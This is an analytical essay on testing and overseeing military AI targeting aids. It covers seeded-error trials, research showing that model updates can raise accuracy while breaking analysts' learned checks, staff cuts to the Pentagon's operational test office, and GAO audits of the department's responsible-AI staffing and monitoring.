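Seeded errors can distinguish between the two. If each of ten analysts receives four wrong marks a week among several hundred ordinary ones, the unit will have 160 results after four weeks. Suppose the analysts accepted 12 per cent of the wrong marks when they qualified and now accept 24 per cent. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a rise, so the unit should look for the cause before it blames anyone. Perhaps the pace has increased, or the second sensor has been out of service for a fortnight.

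Planting errors in live work is dangerous if one of them can lead to a strike. The software must therefore remove each planted error after the analyst decides and before the strike cell sees it, and testers should try hard to make this safeguard fail before they rely on it. If they cannot make it reliable, the unit can use recorded images during quiet hours instead, although analysts will then know they are practising.

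### Changes that call for a new test, grade or course

The manual requires programme managers to decide, before fielding, what will trigger further testing. For the launcher-finding aid, the triggers might be:

| Change | Test | Risk grade | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Compare it with the old version image by image, then run a short trial with analysts | Review if it makes new kinds of error | Show crews where it now fails |
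| New camera or computer | Repeat part of the live test | Usually unchanged | Only if the display or the errors change |
| New terrain or a new enemy decoy | Test in those conditions | Review | Add examples |
| New recipient or new kind of decision | Repeat the operational test for that use | Assign a new grade | Train the new users |
| Half the time for each mark | Repeat the trial with seeded errors | Raise it if the old grade assumed a good check | Practise at the new pace |
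| Analysts accept too many seeded errors | Check the display and workload | Raise it until the rate recovers | Refresher course |
| Wrong strike, or one narrowly avoided | Reproduce the error | Suspend the use while investigating | Teach the case |

The amount of retesting has to be in proportion to the change. If every software correction required two weeks of trials with eight crews, engineers would save up corrections and release them once a year, leaving known faults in service until then. Most changes need only an overnight test on recorded images and an hour with a few analysts.

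Units should also rehearse going back to the old version of the software, because it may not work with a new camera and analysts who joined last month may never have used it.

### An update that improves the model and harms the crew

Suppose engineers test a new version of the aid on 500 recorded cases. The old version was right on 470 and the new one is right on 480. The new version corrects 15 of the old errors but gets five cases wrong that the old version got right.

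Whether the new version helps depends on what the analysts had learned about the old one. Suppose all 30 of the old version's errors were wrong marks in hazy images. The analysts know this, so they accept marks in clear air and check every hazy one against radar, which exposes 90 per cent of the errors. The new version makes only 15 errors in haze, but it also makes five in clear air, where nobody checks.

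| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, crew knows the new fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in haze | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Errors in clear air | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Errors that get past the crew | 3 | 6.5 | 2 |

The updated model makes a third fewer errors, but more than twice as many reach the strike cell. If the five new errors occur in a recognisable setting, such as lorries on snow, the crew can learn to check those images too. Only two errors would then reach the strike cell, and the update would be an improvement for the whole team.

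If the analysts had checked nothing, the update would have helped at once, cutting the number of errors reaching the strike cell from 30 to 20. With these figures, the update does harm whenever the crew catches more than two-thirds of the errors in haze. Crews with the best checking habits therefore have the most to lose from an unexplained change.

Testers should also be careful about what they conclude from 500 cases. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to five about 4 per cent of the time. The true share of newly wrong cases could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 per cent. At the upper end, a unit handling 1,000 cases a week would meet about 23 new errors a week, in places where its analysts may not be looking.

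### Research on updates and expectations

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Paid online workers judged whether products on an imaginary assembly line were defective, with advice from a simulated AI, and could learn where the advice tended to be wrong. An update that made the AI more accurate could make the team's results worse if the new version made mistakes where people had come to trust it.

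The paper proposes measuring an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. For the aid this is 465 out of 470, or 98.9 per cent. The table shows that even with a score this high, the five newly wrong answers can outweigh the whole improvement. Testers should therefore examine each of these cases and compare them with what analysts say they no longer check.

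Bansal and colleagues also retrained models on data about criminal reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, and found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They added a penalty for new errors to training. Developers can use this penalty to make an update more compatible, though they sometimes have to give up part of the gain in accuracy. A crew that relies heavily on its knowledge of the aid might be better off with 477 right answers and no new errors than with 480 right answers and five new errors.

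Later work suggests the problem is common. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, found that chance in training can cause new errors even when the data have not shifted. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, reduced new errors by giving extra weight to the cases the old model got right. Both papers compared model outputs, so they do not show how people would respond.

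The assembly-line game is only a rough guide to military crews. Its players could quickly find out when the advice was wrong, but analysts in service rarely do. Without that quick feedback, analysts may have a vaguer idea of the aid's faults, which an update would disturb less. They may also keep believing it for longer after it has become false.

A force can write better update notices without settling this. A useful notice describes where the new version makes mistakes and how analysts can check for them, for example, "In clear air over snow, this version sometimes marks long lorries as launchers, so check with radar." A notice that gives only the rise in accuracy, such as from 94 to 96 per cent, encourages analysts to relax.

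To retest a model after a change, the force has to know that it has changed. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from a Washington think tank, recommends contracts that require companies to share how they designed a system and which parts use AI. A contract for a commercial language model could also require notice before each change and access to the new version in time to test it. Without such a clause, the model could change overnight, and a staff officer who had learned where to check its summaries for errors could find them going wrong in different places.

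### Fewer people to oversee the tests

This work needs staff, and the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing has had fewer since May 2025. Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of good systems. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

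Accounts of the office's size before the cut differ. Military Times counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff. In the tables of GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the authorised civilian posts add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. A letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a critic of the cut, cites a GAO figure of 126 posts before it. The first cut was therefore between about 63 and 76 per cent, and the office had regained 15 posts by January.

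The number of programmes the Director oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, for several reasons according to GAO. Based on GAO's tables, there were about three programmes for each civilian post before the cut and just under four in January 2026. There would have been nearly six if the 92 programmes that left the list had stayed on it.

The averages also don't reflect a loss of expertise. The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they were now assessing more programmes, programmes outside their field, or both, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. These staff have an interest in a larger office, but GAO itself concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight, while acknowledging that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. A halt to work on a support contract also interrupted access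 to test data for about two months.

Middle-tier programmes are a particular worry for AI because a new AI tool could easily qualify as a rapid prototype, and its test plan would then probably never reach the Director. According to the Warren letter, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programmes were on the Director's list in February 2026. Staff told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid some tests, though nobody has shown that a service chose it for that reason.

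Congress has had trouble finding out what the cut has done. It asked the office for a report within 60 days of passing its 2026 funding law, but the office had not delivered one by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble a detailed profile of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

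That danger is real, since harmless facts can be combined into something useful to an adversary. But it is a better reason to leave out some details than to withdraw everything, including reports that any adversary could have copied years ago. Engineers on other programmes can still read the reports with a department access card, but outside researchers can no longer use them to see whether faults recur.

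The cut has reduced the number of people who can tell a service that its test was too easy. Operational testing continues because the services' own test agencies still run the tests.

### What auditors found about AI programmes

In August 2025 the department also moved oversight of AI, placing its Chief Digital and AI Officer, who had reported to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this an effective demotion and quotes a retired general who thought it signaled to the force that AI was no longer a priority. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, took the opposite view in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), arguing that the office could now concentrate on delivering tools. Both could be right, because the office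 may deliver software faster while losing influence over how carefully others test theirs.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined that second job. The department's January 2026 AI strategy had prioritised speed, and officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February. The AI office's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help programmes make their systems safe and lawful, had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan remained unfinished in April. A working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because its staff were writing guidance on generative AI.

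Three people cannot follow 378 projects. If they divided the projects equally and worked 46 weeks a year, they would have less than two days a year for each one. The three can write guidance and answer difficult questions, but the programmes have to do the monitoring.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after fielding, and four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles, according to KJZZ. Six had identified risks in operational use, which is a good sign if it means they had looked for them. Ten projects are too few to estimate how many of the 378 lack monitoring, and some were at an early stage. But a team that has not planned for monitoring may not build the logs it needs, and adding them later can be expensive.

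The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during the restructuring.

### The new doctrine and the planned command

The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 would make monitoring more urgent. When AI starts an action and a person monitors it, the action can begin without her approval. If she needs 40 seconds to recognise a mistake and the system acts after 20, she will be too late to stop it. Before approving such a use, an official should see test results showing how many wrong actions crews noticed and how long they took to stop them.

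NDTV reports that the doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The doctrine makes commanders responsible for the effects of an attack, whatever automated tool they use. That responsibility is fair only if commanders receive the monitoring results, since they can't correct a fault they don't know about.

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planners want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs authority from Congress, but the planners wrote that the Defense Secretary can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not come. The main deadlines Vincent lists cover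 guidance to the forces, robotics careers, talks with Congress and the nomination, but not testing.

A single drone command could improve monitoring. An error that one unit sees twice a year looks like bad luck, but 20 such units reporting to the same office would produce 40 cases a year, enough to reveal a pattern. However, the command will exist to distribute drones quickly, so it would have a conflict of interest if it also decided whether they had performed well enough. The services separated testers from programme managers to avoid the same conflict, and the command would need a similar separation.

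### Speed and rigour

Delaying a system can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new anti-drone gun would save three lives a month at a base under attack, so that four more months of testing would mean 12 more deaths. If the tests have one chance in five of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill 30 people before anyone corrected it, they save six lives on average, and the force should field the gun now. The force should wait if the fault would instead bring down an airliner with 150 people aboard, because the tests would then save 30 lives on average.

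Militaries also learn things from fielding a system that they cannot learn on a test range. Troops find uses that the designers never considered, and the enemy uses decoys that testers would not have thought of. Hegseth argued in January that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may well be right when the system forecasts ammunition needs, or when a base is losing people every week.

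His argument depends heavily on monitoring. If someone notices the gun's fault after five deaths instead of 30, the expected loss from fielding early falls from six lives to one. If nobody is watching, the force bears the full risk and learns little from it. Cutting the staff who record and investigate failures therefore weakens the case for fielding early as well as the case for caution.

It is also unclear whether testing causes most of the delay. Major American programmes now expect to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from ten in 2019. Programmes often blame problems found in testing, but GAO thinks the tests usually expose plans that were unrealistic from the start. Skipping a test would leave such faults for the troops to find. GAO agrees with impatient officials that a single large test at the end does little to speed up a programme. In December 2025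 it made 13 recommendations for earlier and more frequent testing. The department fully agreed with seven and partly with five. MeriTalk reports that the Navy rejected one, on formal arrangements for users' comments, saying its policy already required programmes to work with fleet operators. According to the Warren letter, the department and the services had addressed none of the 13 by August 2026.

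The best argument for rigour is that a rushed system may protect nobody. Patriot gave little protection after its second accident in 2003, because the Air Force no longer let the batteries fire freely. The people harmed by an error are also often not those who benefit from fielding a system quickly. Soldiers at a base benefit from getting an anti-drone gun early, but passengers flying past it have not agreed to the risk. Every copy of a model has the same faults, so an update that reaches 40 units overnight can create the same blind spot in all of them.

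In most cases, a force can get much of the benefit of fielding a system quickly by starting small. It could give the anti-drone gun to the base that is losing people, close the nearby air corridor, and send a tester with the first crew. For the launcher-finding aid, it could release an update to two units and investigate every mark on which the old and new versions disagree. In the example above, that means 20 cases in 500, which an analyst with a second sensor could check in 40 minutes. The other 38 units would go without the improvement for a week or two, and an observant enemy might learn something from the first two. A staged release seems worth these drawbacks where a wrong mark can kill, but not for an aid that only sets the order in which analysts open images.
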